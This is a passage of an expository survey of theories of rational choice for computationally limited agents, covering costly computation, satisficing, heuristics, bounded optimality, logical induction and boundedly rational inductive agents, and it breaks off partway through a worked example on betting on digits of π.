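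The model also explains why people pay for information that seems irrelevant to their decision. Suppose a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2^20 combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about $0.95. If it learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is certain to get the secret. Almost anyone would pay a lot for those digits, even though the standard calculation values them at nothing because they don't change the probability of any particular secret.

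Halpern and Pass's definition, unlike the original, does not guarantee that a best program exists. If the agent can choose from infinitely many programs, there may be only a series of ever better programs whose values approach a limit.

### How reading costs produce biases

In this model, an agent that loses a little utility for each piece of evidence it reads will eventually stop reading and ignore the rest. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions, and why two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

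Suppose a juror starts out undecided about whether a defendant is guilty. Each piece of evidence points the right way with probability 0.7, a correct verdict is worth 1, and reading each piece subtracts 0.04. If she stops as soon as one side is ahead by one piece, she gets 0.66 on average. Waiting for a lead of two gives about 0.71, and a lead of three gives about 0.67, so the best rule is to stop at a lead of two.

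Two jurors who follow this rule are presented with the same four pieces of evidence, one for innocence and then three for guilt. The first juror has already heard one piece for innocence. The next piece puts innocence two ahead, so she stops listening. The second juror has already heard one piece for guilt. The piece for innocence cancels it out, and the next two put guilt two ahead, so she stops. The first juror is now about 84% sure of innocence, and the second is about 84% sure of guilt. Had the first juror listened to everything, she would have had two pieces for innocence and three for guilt, and would have leaned toward guilt.

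The preference for the status quo has a similar explanation. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those already in a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. Someone who knows her plan from experience and is fairly happy with it may reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the effort.

These explanations show that a bias need not be a mistake in the use of limited resources. They are weaker evidence that people have the biases for this reason, because a theorist who can choose the penalty for thinking can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal. To rule this out, someone would have to measure the penalty separately.

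### Agents with a fixed number of states

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) compares this model with one in which computation is free but limited. The agent is a finite automaton, which game theorists use to model limited memory. It moves between N internal states in response to signals. The theorist again looks for the best program within the limit.

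The economist Andrea Wilson applied this to an agent that has to decide whether the world is good or bad. The agent receives a long series of signals and doesn't know when it will have to decide. With unlimited memory, the agent would count every kind of signal, and the order wouldn't matter. Wilson showed that the best automaton with N states ignores all but two signals, the strongest one for each answer. Its states form a line, and it tends to move left on the signal for "good" and right on the signal for "bad". Once it reaches either end, it is very unlikely to leave.

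These sticky ends produce polarisation. For example, two automata with states numbered 0 to 4 might start in states 1 and 2. Early evidence for "good" moves each one step to the left, so the first is now in state 0. When the evidence then turns towards "bad", the second moves all the way to state 4, while the first probably stays in state 0.

If the world can change, a program that rarely leaves its end states is at a disadvantage. Halpern and colleagues studied an agent that chooses between a safe action, which pays 0 and gives no signal, and a risky one, which pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. The world switches between good and bad with probability 0.001 in each round. Even an agent that always knew whether times were good or bad could average only 0.5 per round, because times are good in half the rounds.

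They couldn't find the best automaton for this problem, but they found a family of simple ones that work well. In state 0, the automaton plays safe and occasionally tries the risky action. In every other state it takes the risk, moving up a state after a good signal and down after a bad one, and ignoring weak signals. It averages more than 0.15 with two states and more than 0.4 with five. As the number of states grows and the world changes more slowly, the average approaches 0.5.

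The two models are closely related. If the penalty for each extra state is large enough, an agent will choose an automaton with N states, so a limit and a penalty can lead to the same program.

### The mind as the machine

In resource-rational analysis, psychologists treat the human mind as the machine M. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) takes the standard of bounded optimality from artificial intelligence and derives from it the strategies people should follow. Lieder (2020) goes further and redefines human rationality as making the best possible use of the mind's limited resources.

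They want this theory partly because infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour, and psychologists have proposed so many rules of thumb that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. If people use the best strategy their minds can run, a researcher who knows the task and the mind's limits can work out that strategy and test it. An older approach, rational analysis, made predictions from people's goals and environment with as few assumptions about mental limits as possible, so it couldn't explain errors that those limits cause.

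Biologists made a similar change when studying how animals find food. They had expected optimal behaviour but found systematic errors, and some began to look for optimal decision mechanisms that work well across many environments.

Resource-rational analysis makes two claims that can come apart. One is about how people should think with the minds they have, and the other is that they actually think that way. People could fall well short of the best strategy without making it a worse standard. (The experiments on this belong to a later section.)

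Both claims require knowing what the limits are. Musslick and Masís point out in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* that an engineer can look up a computer's speed and memory, but cognitive scientists don't agree on what limits the brain. The brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, yet people can't follow two conversations at once. People also recognise faces easily but struggle with two-digit arithmetic. While the limits are disputed, a researcher can often defend the claim that a strategy is optimal by assuming different limits.

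The limits can also change. Someone who practises the piano spends years making difficult movements automatic, and can then do other things at the same time. Musslick and Masís write this as

B_(t+1) = L(c_t, B_t, E)

where B_t stands for the mind's limits at time t, c_t for what it is doing, and L for the effect of learning. The best way to use a mind today then depends on what kind of mind it will produce tomorrow.

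The original definition can handle some of this. A program can store what it learns in the machine's memory, and V evaluates the whole history, so practice can be worthwhile if it improves later results. But the hardware has to stay fixed. The line between hardware and program is clear in a computer, but nobody knows where to draw it in a brain.

### Best for which tasks?

A program is bounded-optimal only for a particular range of tasks. In the prime number example, suppose someone picks a number below 2^40 at random. About 3.75% of these numbers are prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" earns about $925 on average. If the person picks primes half the time, the same program earns nothing on average, and passing is better.

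Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, supports bounded optimality as a goal but regards the lack of a clearly best program as one of its two main problems. His example is an agent called Mary, who has to predict 100 yes-or-no outcomes and learns after each one whether she was right. Many learning algorithms would suit her, but none is clearly best across all the kinds of data she might see.

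A broader range of tasks also changes what counts as good performance. An agent that has to hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets can't devote its whole memory to any one of them, so the best program overall may be mediocre at each. Das suggests this could explain some human departures from decision theory. If so, a poor result on a single task doesn't prove that a person's way of thinking is bad, but the claim that it's optimal also becomes harder to disprove.

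His answer is to test programs on the problems they would face in use. This works well for a mail sorter, whose designer can record when letters arrive, but it helps less with a decision unlike any made before.

In the π bet, which program is bounded-optimal depends on the range. If the range contains only the 10^100-th digit, the bounded-optimal program is the one that immediately takes the right option, which doesn't help the bettor. If the range instead contains a vast number of remote digits, and about half of them are 1 (as mathematicians expect but haven't proved), a program that always takes the 0.6 beats one that always takes the digit. Only a program that can predict enough of the digits could do better. This gives the bettor a reason to take the 0.6, which the ideal theory could not provide. But the reason applies only if she treats her bet as one of many, and the definition doesn't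 specify which others to include.

Rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best overall results, faces a similar problem. Russell and Subramanian mention it as an earlier move from judging acts to judging policies, although its supporters had other reasons. Critics object that following a rule is pointless when one can see that breaking it would be better. Bounded optimality has a good reply. If an agent can spot the exception in time, and checking for such exceptions is worth the effort overall, the best program already includes the check. Advice to make an exception is no use to an agent that can't spot it in time.

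### A designer with limits too

Das also raises the problem that someone has to find the program. This means the designer has to optimise instead of the agent. For any reasonably complex task, finding the best program is extremely hard, and so is proving that it is the best.

Even among lists of rules, finding the best one can be hard. Russell and Subramanian cite a result by John Binder for designers who don't know the deadline distribution and can learn about it only by asking for one value at a time. In the worst case, the number of questions they need to find the best list grows exponentially with the number of rules, whatever method they use.

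A deeper difficulty is that the designer needs probabilities for mathematical claims. Once the machine, the environments and the utilities are fixed, V(l, M, E) is a mathematical fact about the program l. A designer who hasn't worked it out has to judge which program is probably best, like the bettor who hasn't computed the digit of π. Halpern and Pass assume that their agent has such probabilities, and they acknowledge that calculating them takes computation too.

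Das replies that it is more reasonable to ask a designer to solve a hard problem once than to ask the agent to solve one before every decision. This reply is less convincing for a person who has to choose her own way of thinking during the limited time she has to decide.

Learning can improve a program without anyone calculating V, and Russell and Subramanian expected it to play a large part in finding good programs. Evolution may have improved the brain in a similar way, but that wouldn't show that the brain is close to the best possible.

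In practice, Das recommends using the best program anyone has found so far, even without proof that no better one exists. Economists modeling a trader should use the program they would trust with their own money. This is sensible advice, but it makes bounded optimality a goal that designers may never reach, much like the ideal theory on the first view. Here, though, designers can often measure their progress by running two programs on the same machine and the same problems to see which does better, without knowing the ideal choice in any of them.

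## Fourth view: stop optimising and use rules that are good enough

People who hold the fourth view think an agent with limited computing power should use rules that do well enough in the situations it meets, rather than aim for the best possible program. They also think one can study and compare such rules without first working out what would be optimal. A designer who follows Das's advice, by contrast, uses the best program anyone has found but still treats the best possible program as the goal.

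### Searching until an option is acceptable

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of ideal decision theory in choices of any complexity. He proposed a much simpler procedure, in which the agent sets an aspiration level that divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. It then examines its options one at a time and takes the first that is sure to lead to a satisfactory outcome. Simon named this procedure satisficing a year later.

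Suppose someone selling a house would be satisfied with $15,000. An obvious objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy her, but she would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that offers often arrive one by one, and she may have to accept or reject the first before she sees the second.

The procedure can save a lot of computation. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 sequences. When he looked only for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tested.

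How much computation an agent saves depends on its aspiration level. If the shortest tour of a list of cities is 999 kilometres long, finding one shorter than 1,000 kilometres may be as hard as finding the shortest. If a tour of 2,000 kilometres is good enough, the agent can use a fast method that never returns a tour more than twice as long as the shortest.

Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when the agent easily finds satisfactory options and fall when it doesn't, so a search that starts with an unrealistically high level can still end. The agent can also look for new options instead of lowering its level. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option led to either a large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability. Many tried to invent safer options that the problem didn't allow.

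An agent can also have several aspiration levels at once. Someone comparing jobs may want a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, and take the first job that offers all three. She doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, as she would if she were maximising expected utility.

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe a study of online used-car sales in which nearly all the dealers start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. This explains why a dealer may ask different prices for two almost identical cars when one has been on sale longer. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut the price sooner.

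In his next paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how little computation an organism needs to survive. His organism wanders at random until it sees food and then goes straight to it. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, every place has ten paths out, and the organism sees three moves ahead. Each move then reveals about 1,000 new places. If the organism can go 100 moves without eating, its chance of starving before it sees food is about one in 22,000. If it sees only two moves ahead, the chance is 37%. The simple rule is enough for an organism that sees three moves ahead because its eyesight and reserves suit the environment.

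### From good outcomes to good procedures

Simon's 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguishes two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. When someone looks for the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, substantive rationality concerns which diet she chooses, and procedural rationality concerns how she looks for it.

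Simon argued that for problems like the travelling salesman problem, a theory of rationality should be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. Prescribing the best tour is pointless if nobody can find it with an acceptable amount of computation. Chess books already follow this approach. Apart from listing opening moves, they mostly teach players which features of a position to notice and which moves to examine.

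Simon had worked on such a procedure himself, for deciding how much a factory should produce in each period. The general method needed far too much computation, so he and his colleagues assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the best plan easy to compute from average forecasts alone. They didn't believe that real costs had exactly this form, but they hoped that the optimal decision in the model would be a good one in the factory, meaning better than what managers would have decided without it.

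Other analysts kept a more realistic model and searched it for a satisfactory plan. Simon counted both approaches as satisficing. He compared the factory method's results with those of existing practice, so he didn't need to know how far they were from the ideal. A defender of the first view could call the method an approximation to the ideal without changing the calculation.

### Plans that can always be improved

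Simon accepted that many problems have a best solution that the agent cannot find. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argued that for realistic plans there is usually no best solution. His argument starts with a one-ton truck and two loads, a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Of the possible single trips, the one that carries both loads has the highest expected value, even though it may damage the truck's springs. Two trips could be better still, but that is a pair of actions, so the agent has to compare plans instead of single actions.

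But plans can nearly always be extended. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to either of two offices, and office 1 is easier to reach. "Deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" may have a higher expected value than "deliver to office 1". "Deliver to office 1, then recharge" is better still, and adding another useful errand to the office 2 plan puts it ahead again. If a plan were rational only when no competing plan had a higher expected value, it would hardly ever be rational to adopt any plan.

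A plan that covers the rest of the agent's existence cannot be extended, but Pollock agreed with Savage that no realistic agent could construct one.

Pollock also gave an example of how well people do without considering every situation. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and earns $100 if it removes the block. A press always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time, and each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The agent has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to press each button once and never look. A first press earns $53 on average (0.55 × $100 − $2), while a second press on a block that didn't move earns only $8. A planner that prepared for every state of knowledge it could reach would have to consider about 10^744 of them.

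Pollock proposed that an agent keep a master plan, made up of all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and improve it piece by piece. If M is the master plan and MΔC is the same plan after a change C, the agent should make the change if

EV(MΔC) > EV(M)

where EV is expected value. When it has to act, it follows the best master plan it has found so far. Pollock distinguished this from satisficing, because a satisficer keeps a plan that reaches its aspiration level, while his agent replaces the plan as soon as it discovers a better one.

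Pollock's claim that there is no best plan is open to doubt. Only finitely many plans fit in a machine's memory, so if expected value ranks them all, at least one of them is best. Knowing that a best plan exists doesn't help the robot find it. Pollock's own rule can also be impractical, because calculating the expected value of even one plan can take too long when part of the world's state is hidden.

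The philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied a similar idea to logic. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he asked how much reasoning an agent must manage to count as having beliefs and desires at all. He answered that it must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would serve its goals, and remove some, but not all, of the inconsistencies among its beliefs. To show why requiring all of them would be too demanding, he imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the Big Bang, this computer could not have checked 138 independent beliefs for consistency. Cherniak's condition is only a minimum, so an agent that meets it may still choose badly.

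### When a simple rule predicts better

So far, simple rules have been a way to save effort. In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-author Brighton (2009) argue that using less information, computation and time can also make judgements more accurate. They study heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore part of the available information.

The explanation lies in two sources of error. Bias is the error that remains when one averages a method's estimates over many samples of data. Variance measures how much the estimates change from one sample to the next. Apart from noise that no method can predict,

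average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose two courier firms take 10 and 12 days on average, and individual deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 6 days. A customer who doesn't know the averages can estimate each firm's average from its own deliveries, or use one combined average for both. The combined average has a bias of 1 day for each firm but half the variance, because it uses twice as many deliveries.

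| Deliveries seen from each firm | Squared error with separate averages | Squared error with one average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 |

With four deliveries from each firm, the customer does better to ignore which firm made which delivery. With a hundred, she does much worse.

Gigerenzer's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has more dropouts. It checks one attribute at a time, starting with the most reliable, and bases the judgement on the first attribute on which the two differ. Multiple regression instead weights every attribute and adds up the results.

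Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared regression with take-the-best in 1999 on 20 data sets, including school dropout rates and property prices. On the cases used to set up the methods, regression was correct 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Regression had fitted its weights partly to chance patterns in the first set of cases.

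Artinger and colleagues report similar results from other fields. In a study by Åstebro and Elhedhli, a rule that counted the good and bad features of new business ventures classified 83% correctly, compared with 79% for a linear model. In 60 other data sets, the best single method of predicting events such as a customer's next purchase was to look only at how long ago the last one happened.

These results don't show that calculation itself does harm. A statistician with little data can also shrink the weights in a regression towards zero, which adds bias and reduces variance but takes more computation. Artinger and colleagues cite comparisons in which heuristics matched or beat more sophisticated methods, but the heuristic's advantage in the courier example comes entirely from a shortage of data, so removing it would take a larger sample rather than a faster computer.

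### The objection that satisficing is optimisation with search costs

Many economists think a well-chosen aspiration level is just the solution to a larger optimisation problem that includes the cost of searching. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each offer she looks at costs her 0.02. If she accepts the first offer above a, she needs 1/(1 − a) looks on average, and the offer she accepts averages (1 + a)/2. Her expected net payoff is

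(1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a)

| Level a | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

At the best level, an offer of exactly a is worth as much as continuing to search. Another look has a probability of 1 − a of producing a better offer, which is better by (1 − a)/2 on average. The gain is therefore (1 − a)²/2, and setting this equal to the cost of 0.02 gives

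a = 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8

On this account, a seller maximises expected utility by accepting the first offer above 0.8, and choosing any other threshold is a mistake.

Simon knew this argument. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he derived the best acceptance price for a house and showed that it equals what the seller can expect to get if she turns down today's offers. But he pointed out that calculating this price requires almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A satisficer doesn't claim to have this information, and often doesn't know what searching costs either.

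Suppose the seller is wrong about the offers and none is ever above 0.8. If she holds out for 0.8, the optimal level under her assumptions, she searches forever and loses 0.02 with every look. A second seller also starts at 0.8 but lowers her level by 0.05 after each rejection. She averages about 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the best possible rule. If the offers do range up to 1, the second seller averages about 0.77 instead of 0.80, so protecting herself against the first seller's mistake costs her about 0.03.

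An economist can answer that a rational seller who was unsure about the offers would give probabilities to several possible ranges and revise them as offers came in. This is true, but she would then have a harder problem to solve and would need more probabilities to solve it. (Whether this series of ever larger problems has to end is a separate question.)

The falling level isn't safe in every case, either. If the second seller lowered it by only 0.001 each time, and no offer was above 0.8, she would need about 36 looks and average only about 0.06. So a satisficer still needs a sensible starting level and a sensible pace for lowering it. Used-car dealers can learn these from earlier sales, but someone selling her only house has less information to use.

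In 1976 Simon granted that satisficing can be formally described as optimisation by adding a penalty for computation. But he thought an important difference would remain, because the task had changed from describing the best solution to devising a practical procedure for making reasonable choices.

### How this differs from choosing the best program

The third and fourth views can recommend the same rule. If the offers really range from 0 to 1 and the seller's machine can run the rule "accept the first offer above 0.8", that rule is both satisficing and bounded-optimal.

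On the third view, the seller's rule, which averages 0.77, is unacceptable if any program her machine could run would average more, even one nobody has thought of. On the fourth view, a better program that nobody has discovered doesn't count against her rule. She has a reason to change it if its results no longer satisfy her, or if someone produces a rule that does better in her market.

The two approaches also require different information. Defining the best program requires a probability for each environment the agent might face and a single utility scale for the results. One can compare two satisficing rules just by trying both in the same market, and an agent with separate aspiration levels for salary and climate may never need a common scale.

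However, this comparison still needs a measure of success, such as profit or the share of correct predictions. Simon himself wrote that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually requires constructing a broader standard that covers both. The fourth view therefore still involves ranking rules, but only those people actually have.

In the π bet, a bettor who would be satisfied with 0.6 takes the certain payment immediately, without needing a probability for the digit. If she had hoped for 0.7, she would try to compute the digit, fail, lower her aspiration level and take the 0.6 too. But if the certain payment were only 0.4, the same process could lead her to accept it, although most people would prefer to bet on the digit. To explain why the bet is better than 0.4, she would have to treat the digit as about equally likely to be 0 or 1, which satisficing gives her no way to justify.

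## Fifth view: change what rational belief requires before the computing is done

People who hold the fifth view think the bettor is right to treat the remote digit of π as about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the usual axioms of probability should not rule this out. They look for rules for an agent that hasn't done the computing yet. Such an agent has logical uncertainty, which means it is unsure about facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't worked out.

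The problem remains even if we count the time spent thinking against the payoff. On the second view, computing the digit was worth 0.2 to a bettor who could otherwise take 0.6, but this figure relied on a probability of one half. If she obeyed the usual axioms, she would already be certain of the digit, so computing it could never change her choice and would be worth nothing. The same would be true of every other computation. The second view therefore depends on probabilities that the axioms rule out. So does the third, since Halpern and Pass assign positive probability to states in which 15 is prime.

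*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how strict the axioms are with a short argument. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is in fact a 7. In standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly rational agent must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

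### Rules that apply only to what the agent knows

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) replied to Savage's question about remote digits. The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them is open to a Dutch book. But a bet on a digit of π pays only when somebody finds out what the digit is. An agent that pays 0.5 for a ticket on 0 when the digit is 1 is bound to lose, yet until someone computes the digit, nobody knows this or can set out to profit from it. Being unsure of an unproved consequence therefore doesn't expose the agent to any sure loss that it could know about.

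Someone who has already computed the digit can win money from the agent. So can someone who bets on a horse race after hearing the result, and we wouldn't call the person who takes that bet irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with a similar observation. A bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the agent doesn't can set up a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient agent would be safe from every Dutch book.

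Hacking's remedy keeps the form of the axioms but ties them to the agent's knowledge instead of to logic. In outline, the changes are:

| Usual requirement | Weakened requirement |
|---|---|
| Every logical truth has probability 1. | Everything the agent knows to be true has probability 1. |
| If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. | The same holds if the agent knows that A and B cannot both be true. |
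| If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. | The same holds if the agent knows that A implies B. |

The bettor knows that the digit is either 0 or 1 and not both, so her two probabilities still have to add up to 1. One half for each is acceptable. If she computes the digit and finds a 1, her probability for that digit rises to 1 and her probability for the other falls to 0. Learning mathematics is then like learning any other fact, such as whether it is raining. The same approach makes sense of Halpern and Pass's impossible states. Someone who hasn't noticed that 15 is 3 × 5 can treat "15 is prime" as a possibility, but has to drop it once she notices.

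Hacking also considered the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a mathematical quantity by random sampling. Suppose someone wants to know how much of a square a quarter circle covers when its radius equals the square's side. She picks 10,000 random points in the square, and 7,850 of them fall inside the quarter circle. She concludes that it covers about 78.5%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. (The exact share is π/4, so she has also estimated π as 3.14.) An ideal agent could learn nothing from this, because the exact share follows from the definition of a circle. On Hacking's approach, the points are evidence about a mathematical fact that she doesn't yet know. The quick simulation in the icy-roads example, which Icard adapted from Hacking, is useful for the same reason.

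Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed his own weaker version of coherence. He also came up with the dynamic probabilities that the second view uses. A chess player may at first think a sacrifice has a 50% chance of winning. After five minutes of analysis she puts the chance at 80%, and after ten minutes she finds a defence and lowers it to 10%. She has been looking at the same position throughout, so only her thinking has changed the probability.

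These ideas permit a probability of one half for the digit, but they don't favour it. An agent that gave the digit a 99% chance of being 1, for no reason, would also satisfy all three weakened requirements. The requirements are also easier to meet if the agent knows less. Someone who has never noticed that two claims conflict can give each a probability of 0.9 without breaking any rule. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that weakening the axioms until a proof is found doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

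### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

"Logical Induction" proposes a standard for rational belief before the computing is done. It judges an agent's probabilities by how they develop over a long time, using a stock market as a model.

The market opens every day, and the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the agent's probability. A separate, slow process produces proofs. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

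The traders in this market are programs. Each day, a trader reads the prices so far and places orders to buy and sell. It may take longer each day, but its running time on day n must grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and the proof appears on day 11. A trader buys one share every day. By the end of day 10 it has spent $5, which is the most it could lose given the proofs available. From day 11 on, every share it holds is certain to be worth $1. By day 100 it has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by $0.50 a day.

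A trader like this exploits the market. More exactly, a trader exploits the market if the set of its possible net worths has a lower bound but no upper bound. This set includes its net worth on every day, under every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what has been proved by that day. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

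This weakens the usual Dutch book requirement, which protects an agent even against a bookmaker who has done more computing than any machine could. A logical inductor needs protection only against traders with limited computing time, and it may lose to any of them for a while.

The criterion also covers statements that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof of its own. If a share in one costs $0.20 and a share in the other costs $0.30, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 in total. Once the proof appears, the shares are together worth at least $10, although nobody will ever know which ones pay. Repeating this trade would produce unlimited gains, so a logical inductor can't keep offering those prices.

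Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist and give an algorithm that computes them. A trader's orders have to change smoothly as prices change, so if it would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Roughly speaking, the algorithm combines many traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. It works without advance information about which traders have found a useful pattern.

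Many other properties follow from the criterion. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves the claim for any single input, but the runs may take longer and longer. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the claim about the n-th input a probability close to 1 by day n, perhaps thousands of years before the program finishes. If the prices of these claims kept falling below $0.95, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish, and make at least $0.05 per share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

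### What the prices do with unpredictable digits

Applying this to π requires defining when a series of digits is unpredictable for a limited agent, because π's digits are completely determined and so aren't random in the ordinary sense. Roughly, the definition requires that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of the series in which a given digit comes up more or less often than it does overall.

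If a series of statements is unpredictable in this sense and a fraction p of them are true, the price of the n-th statement on day n approaches p. The price approaches 0.1 for the statement that a remote decimal digit is a 7, and 0.5 for the statement that a remote binary digit is a 1. If the price for binary digits stayed at 0.4, a trader that bought one share in each statement would gain 0.1 per share on average once the digits became known. As long as it never had too much at stake at once, it could make unlimited gains from a limited investment.

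The digits must be far enough out that the agent can't compute them in time. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms. Nobody has proved that the digits at these positions are unpredictable, so the conclusion about π depends on assuming that they are.

Good probabilities need not match the frequency of truth at all times. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each group is entirely true or entirely false depending on one remote digit. An agent that can't predict these digits should give every statement a probability of one half. If the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the 1,111 statements are true. The agent's probabilities are then far from the frequency of truth, even though it had no better way of choosing them.

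The fifth view can explain why 0.5 is a better price for the digit than 0.7, which the first view could not. A market that kept charging 0.7 for unpredictable digits would lose money to a simple program. At a price of about 0.5, the first option in the π bet is worth less than the certain 0.6 and more than a certain 0.4. This approach also avoids a difficulty for bounded optimality, since no one has to decide which other bets belong with this one. Any pattern that an efficient trader can use will eventually affect the price.

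Logical induction also supports the second view's assumption that current estimates equal the average of later ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current probabilities approach what it expects its later ones to be. If they didn't, a trader could profit from the predictable change.

### What logical induction lacks

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and name three drawbacks. It uses its computing resources inefficiently. It doesn't make decisions, including decisions about what to think about. Its good properties hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor.

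The second drawback matters most for Savage's question about the effort of thinking. A logical inductor assigns a probability to the digit, but it also keeps refining its probabilities for every other statement in its language, whether or not a decision depends on them. An agent with one minute to choose between two routes would want to spend it on the claims that could change its choice.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or others have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has the first 12, but no computable method can have all 17. For example, none can both reach consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every general claim about numbers as more and more of that claim's instances are confirmed.

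It might seem easy to turn a logical inductor into a decision maker by using its probabilities to calculate expected utilities. Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails, citing an argument by Garrabrant. The agent would need to know what would happen if it took each option, including the options it is never going to take, and the market gives no reliable answer about those. Occasionally choosing at random would help, because the agent would then see some results of every option. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require this. (The hardest cases, in which the result depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice, belong to the question of whether a limit is only ever a loss.)

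### Advice that keeps its promises

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore apply a similar idea directly to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one option from a finite set and estimates the reward it will receive. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, but never finds out what reward the other options would have given.

The agent has access to a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option for each decision and promise a reward. For example, one might recommend the digit of π and promise 0.45. The collection can be any set of programs, such as all those that run within a certain time.

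Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

The first is that it doesn't overestimate. Over the first T decisions, its average overestimate is

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward)

and in the long run this must not stay above zero by any fixed amount. An agent with an average estimate of 0.7 and an average reward of 0.5 would violate the condition.

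The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more reward than the agent estimates. If a hypothesis does this infinitely often, the agent must test it to justify continuing to ignore it. A test is a decision in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total reward from its tests minus the total reward it promised in them. The agent may keep ignoring the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

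Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid having to test anything by always estimating 1. To meet both conditions, it has to find advice that is as good as claimed.

AIXItl also chooses among programs by their estimates of the reward they will obtain, but it requires a proof that each program never overestimates. Oesterheld and colleagues replace the proof with a track record, so a program that gives good advice can succeed even if nobody can prove anything about it.

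### Choosing between a digit and a sure payment

The agent repeatedly chooses between a digit of π and a sure payment x, which can change each time. In round t, the digit is the one in position 2^t of the binary expansion, so the positions quickly become too remote to compute. Oesterheld and colleagues show step by step how the two conditions lead to the right choices:

1. Suppose the agent only has to avoid overestimating. It could then always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. Its average estimate would be 0.5, which is also its average reward if half the digits are 1. This condition by itself doesn't affect its choices at all.
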